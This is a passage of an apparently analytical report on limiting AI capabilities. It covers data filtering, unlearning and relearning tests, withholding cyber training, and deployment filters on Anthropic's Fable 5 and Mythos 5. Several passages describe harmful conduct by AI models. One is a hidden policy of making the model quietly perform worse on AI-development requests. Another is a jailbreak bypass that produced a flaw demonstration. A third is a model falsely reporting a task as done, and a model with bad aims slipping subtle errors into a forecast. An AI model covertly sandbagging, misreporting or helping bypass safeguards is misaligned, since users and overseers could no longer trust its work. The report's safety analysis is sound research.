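Researchers reserved a small part of each layer of a network for biology, then trained the network on English Wikipedia. Articles labeled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the software switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network, since some of them might contain unlabeled biology. After training, the developer can keep the reserved weights for a version with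 knowledge of biology or set them to zero for a version without it.

SGTM works well even when some labels are missing. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it performed about as well in Spanish as if it had been trained normally on fewer than one million Spanish tokens. Once the reserved part specializes in Spanish, training on unlabeled Spanish text mostly changes that part too. With filtering, the model learns from all the Spanish text that the filter misses.

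The method slowed general learning by 5 to 6%. But the Wikipedia model had 254 million weights, and the researchers measured only how well it predicted text, because a model that small can't do much else.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, GRAM, on models with up to 5 billion weights. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had their own removable module. An operator can switch on any combination, so four modules allow 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

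As the models grew, GRAM continued to match filtering closely, both in what the models lost and in what they kept. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on tiny networks, although 5 billion weights is still small. GRAM doesn't protect the full version of the model, which the developer has to keep, so a thief who copied that version would get every module.

### Training against a subject

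Developers can also use the documents they filter out to further reduce what a model learns about a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first removed the most strongly medical documents until they had cut 20% of the tokens. After every 50 steps of normal training, they added one step on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, with the direction of learning reversed. The reversed steps made medical text harder for the model to predict, while the normal steps kept improving its predictions of other text.

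The researchers then counted how much medical research text each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. At 1.03 billion weights, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens and the filtered one 0.10 million, a twentyfold difference. At 113 million weights, the difference was only threefold. Suppression barely affected performance on general text but did some damage to performance on biology.

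Glarou and Jaggi point out that these are small amounts of training. Two million tokens is about twenty novels, or 0.01% of the model's original training data. Suppression greatly improved on the filter, but the filter was weak.

### Filters for protein models

Some developers already rely on filtering to keep specialized biological models safe. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from words. They can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the models' weights.

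The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well such exclusions last. The researchers trained models based on the design of ESM-2, an older protein model, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

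Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins but barely affected it on other proteins. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 on average for viral proteins. The damage grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's language models.

But the protection was cheap to undo. Restoring the largest model's lost performance took at most 24 exaFLOPs (24 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations), which costs under $80 in chip time and is less than half a percent of the model's original training compute. The compute needed rose steeply with model size, from under 0.04 exaFLOPs for a model with 35 million weights, so filtering might protect a much larger model better.

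The $80 excludes the cost of finding the sequences, but most are in public databases, so O'Brien and colleagues' hope that scarce data will stop people doesn't apply here. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their results somewhat support controlling the data, because the models needed examples from a given family of viruses to predict its proteins well.

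### Unlearning after training

All of these methods except circuit breaking require a developer to plan ahead. Unlearning works on a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to pay to train a new one.

In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP questions together with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A network converts text into long lists of numbers that its later layers use. RMU adjusts the weights so that text on a forbidden subject produces numbers close to a random pattern, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before. The later layers then get little usable information from a question about the forbidden subject.

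RMU can lower test scores a lot, and it became a standard baseline for newer methods. The table shows how much text on the removed subject each model needed to match an unfiltered model.

| Model and subject | RMU | Document filtering | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 million weights, biology (Shilov and colleagues) | 13 million tokens | 85–92 million | 92 million (SGTM) |
| 1.03 billion weights, medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 0.15 million tokens | 0.10 million | 2.09 million (DETER) |
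| 1.8 billion weights, medicine (Rathi and Radford) | 1 unit | 1.5 units | 13 units (token filtering) |

The figures are comparable only within a row. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed almost a thousandth as much text as Shilov and colleagues' to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart, probably because the gap was smaller. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages but was tested on research papers, so its score was fairly easy to match. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on Wikipedia's biology articles and tested on more of them. RMU looks better than filtering in the second row only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to an already filtered model.

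Standard fine-tuning can undo most of RMU's effect, even when nobody intends it to. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, a published model with 35 billion weights, and its WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. After 250 million tokens of such fine-tuning, the score rose to 78.3%, regaining nearly nine-tenths of the loss. A company that adapted such a model for customer service might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

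Jin and colleagues propose REX, a method that moves knowledge into a removable part of an already trained model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX adds copies of the experts whose frequency of use differs most between dangerous and general text. The developer then trains the model further, concentrating the dangerous knowledge in the copies and training the original experts on general text without them. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and uses a little RMU to clean up any dangerous knowledge that remains. This lowered Qwen3.5's score to 32.4%, and the score rose only to 42.8% over the same 250 million tokens.

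This comparison favors REX because Jin and colleagues reattach the removable experts during the later training, so that the experts can absorb any dangerous knowledge, and then delete them again. A developer can do this before publishing a model, but a company that downloads the public version can't, because it doesn't have those experts. The result is therefore better evidence that REX still works after further training by the developer than after further training by anyone else.

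### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

Suppose two people fail a Portuguese test. One spoke the language as a child and has forgotten it, while the other never learned it. Their scores are the same, but after a month in Lisbon the first will probably be far ahead. Evaluators use much the same idea to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or merely stopped showing it.

They give the model a fixed amount of training on the missing subject and watch how quickly it improves. Roland and colleagues use about half a million tokens and keep the model's best result. A filtered model provides the reference, because it has never seen the removed material. If $T$ is the amount of text a treated model needs to match an unfiltered one, and $T_f$ is the amount a filtered model needs, then a useful measure is

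$$D = \frac{T}{T_f}$$

A value far below 1 means that much of the knowledge was still there. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, $D$ was 13/92, or about 0.14, for RMU and 1 for SGTM, using the stricter of their two filters as the reference. RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge, while the model treated with SGTM relearned biology as slowly as one trained without the removed articles. DETER's value of about 20 means that suppression also made the subject harder to learn, because the absence of the knowledge alone would give a value of about 1.

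A model's score before retraining can be very misleading. Rathi and Radford's RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text than their filtered models, but it caught up first during retraining. Glarou and Jaggi saw something similar when they changed how their training software kept its running averages. One setting made suppression look far stronger, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

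Evaluators can also change the form of the test, since hidden knowledge may show up in one form and not in another. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with and without visible options, added worked examples to the prompt, and disturbed the model's internal signals. Shilov and colleagues checked whether their model had become worse at biology text in general or had only learned to avoid a few telltale words, and found that its errors had risen broadly.

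None of these tests can prove that knowledge is gone, since a better tester might find a faster way to bring it back. This report's definition of capability counts further training as elicitation, so hidden knowledge is still a capability. But enough training can teach almost any model almost anything, so the amount of retraining needed to recover the knowledge is more informative than a verdict of "removed" or "not removed".

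### Rare facts and general reasoning

Filtering works best against dangers that depend on precise facts found in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why it worked for biological threats but has had mixed results for toxic language. A model can't guess the result of an obscure virology experiment, but removing facts does little to change its propensity for abuse, which only takes words it could have learned anywhere. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

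Filtering training data can only partly keep a model from helping with biological weapons. Some steps depend on details from a small specialist literature, which a filter can remove. But planning a project and working out why an experiment failed are general skills that a model also learns from ordinary chemistry and engineering. WMDP-Bio tests facts, so a model that scores near chance might still help someone who already has them.

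The protein models give a rough idea of how far general knowledge can replace missing data. As model size grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations. Learning from other proteins evidently helped, but it didn't make up for most of the missing data. Language models with much stronger reasoning might make up for more of it.

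Breaking into computers probably depends less on rare facts. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from research papers on the subject, and removing it made the model worse at predicting the text of such papers. But the model may not have become worse at finding flaws in software, because it had also learned from a large collection of ordinary code, and many flaws are simple mistakes that a good programmer can spot by working out what the code does. Deception may be even harder to filter out, since novels, court reports and histories are full of it.

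Filtering could still be useful even when a model can work out the missing facts. Rathi and Radford note that such a model would have to write out much of its reasoning, which gives monitoring software more chances to detect this. But a filter strict enough to stop a model from learning to find software flaws would have to remove much of the data that teaches it to program.

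## Holding back one skill while the others improve

A developer can also leave the training text unchanged and limit what the model practices, by never rewarding it for breaking into software. This works only if practicing ordinary programming doesn't also teach the model that skill.

The fullest public test of this approach is Anthropic's work on its Claude models in 2026. Sonnet models are cheaper, Opus models are stronger, and Mythos models are stronger still. Anthropic lets only vetted users use Mythos models without extra filters. The first, Mythos Preview, was so much better at attacking software than earlier models that Anthropic limited its release and began trying to hold back the same skill in other models.

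### Four models with less cyber training

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that Anthropic claims to have used new techniques to selectively reduce the model's cyber capabilities. The model still improved at programming, scoring 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

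It is harder to tell whether the cyber skills fell. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 (the test report that accompanies a new model) compares Opus 4.7 with the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 rather than with Opus 4.6, the more obvious choice. In a test called CyberGym, Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the known flaws and Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 65.2%. The techniques may have slowed Opus 4.7's progress, but these figures can't show by how much.

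Anthropic then adopted a milder policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, from June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, both state that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz reports that Anthropic had taken the same approach with Opus 4.8. Under this policy, the company does nothing to reduce the model's cybersecurity skill, and the model keeps whatever it learns from ordinary programming.

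### What the headline figures count

Press reports on Opus 5 focused on one test, OSS-Fuzz. Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 in 80%, but Opus 5 produced only 4 working exploits (code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants), while Mythos 5 produced 13. Based on these results, improving a model's programming seems to automatically make it better at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them.

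Anthropic built the test from a Google project of the same name. The model gets about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error and 0.4 for writing to memory that should be off limits. The next two grades require increasing control over what it writes and where, and the top grade of 1.0 requires a control-flow hijack, which redirects the program to run something else. The 79.4% is the share of targets on which Opus 5 caused at least a crash, and the 4 exploits are the targets on which it reached the top grade.

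Both comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. The finding rates may have reached the limit of the test. Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of targets, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a stronger model from September, reports 78.7%. The exploit counts are small, because even Mythos 5 reached the top grade on fewer than 2% of targets. If the two models were equally good, their 17 combined successes would still split at least as unevenly as 4 and 13 about one time in twenty.

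Anthropic's other tests produced more successes to compare. In one, the model is given crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and has to turn one into code that reads and copies a secret. Another, ExploitBench, supplies 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards up to 16 flags for steps toward full control. Anthropic's filters were off for all the scores below.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | OSS-Fuzz: top grade | Firefox: full exploits | ExploitBench: average flags |
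|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.6% | 0 | 0% | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (skill reduced) | – | 0 | 1.2% | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (practice withheld) | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 5.6 |
| Sonnet 5 (practice withheld) | 54.5% | 0 | 0% | 4.2 |
| Opus 5 (practice withheld) | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 10.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | 9.9 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% | 10.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% | 12.6 |

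(The Sonnet 5 card gives 38.5% as the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 failed. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both give it as the share on which it scored, so this is probably a slip.)

Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and the gap is clear on Firefox. But it is much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 achieved full control in 2 of 410 ExploitBench runs, while Opus 5 did so in 99 and Mythos 5 in 132. If Anthropic withheld exploit practice from both Opus models, most of the improvement between them came from something else, presumably better programming and reasoning.

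The Firefox results also suggest that Opus 5 can partly exploit flaws as well as find them. Opus 5 got at least as far as controlling one of the processor's registers, the first stage of exploitation, in 87.2% of trials, and Mythos 5 did so in 90.0%. The models differ mainly in how often they go from this partial control to full control. Anthropic treats Opus 5's partial scores as evidence that it is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, but those scores measure the first stage of exploitation, because the test supplies the crashes.

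The UK's AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once inside. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed an attack on one, a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, which the institute calls comparable to Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic defenses, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

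### Whether the policy caused the gap

SecurityWeek writes that Anthropic presents the gap in exploit skill between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as deliberate. But the models differ in more than their cyber training. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, whereas it sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5. Withheld practice could also explain the gap only if Mythos 5 had more practice at cyber tasks than Opus 5 did.

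A slightly weaker model could produce the same pattern without any special policy. Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, each of which has to succeed, and that the model gets each step right with probability $p$. Its chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

If finding a flaw takes 2 steps and exploiting it takes 20, a model that completes each step with probability $p = 0.98$ finds 96% of flaws and exploits 67%. A model with $p = 0.95$ finds 90% and exploits 36%. A small drop in reliability at each step therefore reduces the model's ability to exploit flaws much more than its ability to find them.

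If this explanation is right, Opus 5 should trail on every long task, but the evidence is mixed. It trails on CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out attacks in many stages, scoring 33.7% against 47.0%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 real flaws to exploit, thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is close to Mythos 5 when both have two hours but falls behind when they have six. On the UK institute's networks, however, a long chain of steps lowered its performance only slightly.

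Mythos Preview is a slightly better comparison. It is older than Opus 5 and probably weaker in general, since Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations. Opus 5 scores a little higher than Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but it reached the top OSS-Fuzz grade a third as often and produced fewer full exploits on Firefox. General weakness in Opus 5 doesn't easily explain this gap. However, Opus 5 also scored slightly higher on ExploitBench, so at most the policy seems to have held back some kinds of exploitation.

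A controlled experiment would start with two copies of one pretrained model. Both would get the same further training, except that one would train on attacks while the other used the same amount of compute to train on programming tasks of similar difficulty. If the second copy matched the first at programming and finding flaws but not at writing exploits, the lack of attack training would be the cause of the difference. Repeating the experiment several times would rule out luck. The testers should then give the weaker copy a little attack training, as researchers did with the filtered models, because if a few hundred examples restore the skill, it was only slightly held back.

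Another difficulty is that a lower test score can reflect more refusals rather than less skill. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the known flaws in CyberGym, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, although it is better at programming. Yet it improved on Sonnet 4.6 in the other three cyber tests, including unguided flaw-finding, which ought to be harder than reproducing a flaw from a description. Refusals may explain part of the drop. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more legitimate ones, and these refusals remain when the filters are off. Repeating the test on a version without refusal training would show whether they lowered the score.

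### What makes a skill separable

Breaking the skills into parts helps explain the results. Finding a memory error is much like ordinary debugging, so training that improves one will improve the other, even if it isn't labeled cyber training.

Writing an exploit requires all of that plus tricks that ordinary programmers almost never use, such as arranging objects in memory so that a stray write lands on something useful. A model that never practices these tricks should be worse at them. The network attacks probably showed no such gap because they require few of these tricks. The UK institute builds its networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and exploiting those takes persistence more than rare technique.

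A model can be good at one skill and weak at a closely related one even when nobody intends it. Anthropic (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a small model, predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, but struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. Design evidently requires some additional ability.

Lack of practice is a weak barrier when a model can learn while doing the task. In ExploitBench, the model gets up to 300 turns and can inspect the error from each failed attempt before trying again. A model that is good enough at debugging may work out the tricks this way, much as one with strong reasoning might reconstruct facts that a filter removed. The jump from 2 full exploits to 99 fits this explanation. It suggests that withholding practice delays a skill by perhaps a generation of models, and that each further gain in general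 ability shortens the delay.

Defenders may need a skill even when a developer can hold it back separately. The Firefox crashes in Anthropic's test came from a joint project with Mozilla, the browser's maker, which fixed the flaws in the next version. A defender with hundreds of crashes needs to know which ones an attacker could use, and the surest way to find out is to try to write the exploit. If a model can crash about 660 of the 830 OSS-Fuzz targets but can't tell which crashes are dangerous, someone else has to identify them. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans customers' code and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1.

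### AI research ability

AI research ability is harder to hold back than hacking ability because it shares even more with ordinary work. Much of AI research is writing code for experiments, finding out why they failed and making programs run faster. Consistent with this, Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at exploits, but Anthropic rates the two as comparable at AI research. Even the cheaper Sonnet 5 made a language model's training code 26 times faster on average, in a test where Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of skilled human work.

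A developer could leave such tasks out of training. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reproduces in the model's card, gives some reason to think that training on them matters. Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks. But every software company pays to make slow code faster, and a model that does this well for a bank's database will probably do it fairly well for a neural network.

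Judgment is the part of AI research that models do worst. METR found Mythos 5.1 below expert level at open-ended research and at assessing conceptual arguments. METR expects real AI research to depend more on foresight, and on finding ways to check one's own work, than most tests do. This weakness looks a bit like the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. But exploit-writing depends on tricks with few other uses, while judgment about what to try next is just as valuable in medicine or engineering, so developers have a strong reason to improve it.

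An example from the Opus 4.8 card shows how general the weakness is. A user wanted to confirm that running a security scan produced the right billing record. After more than a thousand turns, the model reported that the scan had succeeded and asked whether there was anything else, and the user had to explain again that they wanted to check the billing record. Anthropic lists this among the reasons the model couldn't replace its researchers. Any customer with a long task would want this fault fixed, and fixing it would also make the model a better AI researcher.

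Safety work also needs the skill, because people who test models for dangerous abilities or try to make unlearning last run training experiments too. AI companies want the skill for their own use, unlike a talent for attacking browsers. A developer that wanted a model to be excellent at programming but poor at AI research would probably do better to deny the model chips, training code and experimental results than to try to leave the skill out of its training.

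## Giving users less than the system can do

A developer can also let a model learn everything and then decide who may use which of its skills. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, with filters on several subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but lacks some of the filters, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend important software.

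### How a request reaches a weaker model

If a Fable 5 user asks how to break into a server, a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that sorts requests, flags the subject as cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, then answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, requests about biology or chemistry and attempts to distill the model also trigger a switch. Companies that build software on Fable 5 get a refusal and the reason for it by default, but they can choose to have Opus answer instead.

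Opus 5, released in July, has a similar filter with two stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the model's internal signals on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges both the input and the output. The check covers files, search results and stored notes as well as the user's question, so a harmless question about a document with suspicious content can trigger a switch.

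Substituting a weaker model limits what the public can do in the filtered subjects to roughly that model's level. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 wrote about a tenth as many full exploits as Mythos 5, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) slightly overstates the limit when it reports that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. A user whom the filter catches therefore loses most of the skill but not all of it, though Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own.

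The ceiling also changes whenever Anthropic picks a new substitute model. By August, Fable 5's biology requests were going to Opus 5. Sending cybersecurity requests there too would have removed much of the protection, because Opus 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits. Anthropic was still sending cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8 when it tested Fable 5's successor in September.

### The burden of false positives

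In Anthropic's early data, the filters switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average is a poor guide to how often any particular user will trigger the filters, because a virologist will trigger them constantly and someone who plans holidays with Fable 5 may never do so. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects the rates that outside testers found.

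| What the tester measured | Share that the filters stopped |
|---|---|
| All user sessions (Anthropic) | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of useful tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got 93.18% with Opus 4.8's help and 55.56% without it, so the filters must have stopped it on more than a third of the questions. On the company's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

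Both scores are valid, but the lower one measures what a customer gets without a substitute model, while the higher one mixes the abilities of two models. Measuring Fable 5's own capability would require the unfiltered model, which outside testers couldn't get. Anthropic can also retune the filters at any time, so an older score may not describe the current product.

Many of the stopped requests were harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a downgrade after its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" The developer Addy Osmani got one for a statistics calculator meant for clinical trial data.

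Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99% of what it blocked would be harmless.

Anthropic also set the filters to block requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. A wide margin catches more attacks. It also limits the damage from attacks that get slightly past the filter, because they usually reach only requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

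The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the strict filters in an essay also titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic was never going to give the public an unfiltered Mythos 5, and that if it had waited for better filters, users would have had Opus for all of their requests instead of 5%. This is a good answer to someone who was downgraded for asking about protein, but a weaker one for a professional biologist, who had to use Opus either way.

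### Loosening the filters

In biology, helpful and harmful requests are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the germ they want to protect against. A person who wants the germ for a weapon can describe the work in the same words. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months.

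Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should stop, added detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules. In August it announced that biology-related switches had fallen by about 85% in its own testing. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or homework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, adds that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task while the company was tuning the filters.

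Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its programming tool about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this drop comes from a change of policy rather than more accurate filters, because Anthropic now lets the public use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Anthropic still expects Fable 5.1's filters to trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

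### Hidden limits on AI development

The most heated dispute concerned a fourth subject, frontier model development, which Anthropic mentioned on page 13 of the system card. Anthropic wanted to limit Fable 5's help with work such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains a large model. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of handing them to another model, but it would answer them less well, and users wouldn't know.

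Anthropic has since removed the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes it. It names three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers that software adds to the model's internal signals to push its behavior in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or selected weights, in this case to make the model less effective at such work.

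Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The company gave separate reasons for limiting this help and for hiding the limit. It worried that Fable 5 would speed up AI development in general, and in particular help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban relied on honesty, so it mainly restrained companies that chose to comply.

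Anthropic gave its reasons for secrecy only afterwards, in a statement that Zvi reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden one more narrowly, release the model sooner and affect very few innocent users.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". He feared that a company willing to do this might one day let a model quietly manipulate a workplace whose use of AI the company considered unsafe. He also suspected that the measure was meant more to protect Anthropic's lead than to improve safety, since the company was open about its other filters. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI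 policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile". Others pointed out that academics could no longer be confident in their tests of the model or in public-interest research that used it.

Anthropic gave in late on 10 June, a day after the launch. It would now visibly send requests about frontier model development to Opus 4.8, and it called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it didn't fully repair trust.

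The critics were right about the secrecy, and the low figure of 0.03% is a weak defense. A visible switch gives an honest user one weaker answer, but a hidden one gives everyone in the field reason to suspect every bad answer, including the ones Anthropic never touched. Suppose a university researcher asks Fable 5 to implement a new training method and the method fails. She can't tell whether her idea was bad or the filter misclassified her as a competitor, and she may publish the wrong conclusion. Hidden limits also make failed tests of a model's capability even harder to interpret.

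The limit itself is easier to defend. Zvi considers it fully legitimate for Anthropic not to want others to use Fable 5 for frontier development. Most of the critics' complaints would not apply to a visible, narrow filter. Lambert had asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier here too, and it eventually did.

### A bypass and a government order

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past the filters. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks nobody can rule such techniques out. The company also decided to keep all traffic from these models for 30 days, so it could spot attacks that can't be detected from a single request. Because of this policy, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests, which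 would have exposed its private questions.

Three days after the launch, the US government received a report of a bypass from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated the flaw. The government responded with an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

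Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and even Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, could write the same demonstration. If so, the researchers got nothing they couldn't have got from the official substitute. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison. It has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would score low on added capability.

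Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and warned that it would flag ordinary programming more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that, on the company's own benchmark, Fable 5's score for diagnosing faults from software logs and similar records fell from 69.67% to 50.33% after the re-release, while its score for connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. Mercor's test can't separate the effect of the classifier from that of any other change in the re-release, but one would expect a filter against flaw-finding to hurt debugging.

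### Checking the person instead of the request

An attacker and a bank's own engineers may use identical words to ask for an exploit, so trusted-access programs check who is asking. Anthropic can lift one restriction at a time, so a vetted biologist may get the model with the biology filter off and the cybersecurity filter still on.

By September, Anthropic had two verification programs. The Cyber Verification Program gave defenders some Opus and Sonnet models with weaker filters, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, run in partnership with the US government, had enrolled its first users of Mythos 5.1.

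Vetting lets the people who most need a skill use it, which neither data filtering nor withheld practice can do. But protection then depends on Anthropic's judgment of people and on those people keeping their accounts secure. Vetting also gives power to whoever decides who gets the strongest systems, and those decisions aren't based only on trustworthiness. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organizations, so a careful hospital laboratory in Poland had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the US government.

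### What the filters leave untouched

Fable 5's dangerous skills all remain in its weights. In the system card, Anthropic estimates that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unfiltered biology skills, for instance by stealing the weights. It doesn't think such states are currently prioritizing this. The filters therefore protect much better against a criminal who pays for access to the model than against a foreign intelligence service.

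The limits on users also don't restrict what Anthropic can do with the model. Its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the release, and its protein designers report that the model sped up parts of their work about tenfold. The limit on AI development is especially lopsided because it keeps outsiders from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, while Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research and development. If the danger is that AI systems will rapidly improve their successors, the restriction doesn't apply in one of the places where this is most likely to happen.

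The filters screen for dangerous subjects such as viruses and exploits, so they offer little protection against a model with bad aims of its own, which could slip a subtle error into a government budget forecast without mentioning either. Anthropic acknowledges that general release gave the model two new ways to cause this kind of harm, by undermining research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It rates the overall risk from such behavior as very low.

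None of this is possible with open-weight models, because people can run them without going through the developer. Lambert likes this because nobody can secretly make a downloaded model worse. Open-weight models also limit how long restricting access can protect the public. By July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index, where Fable 5 ranked second.

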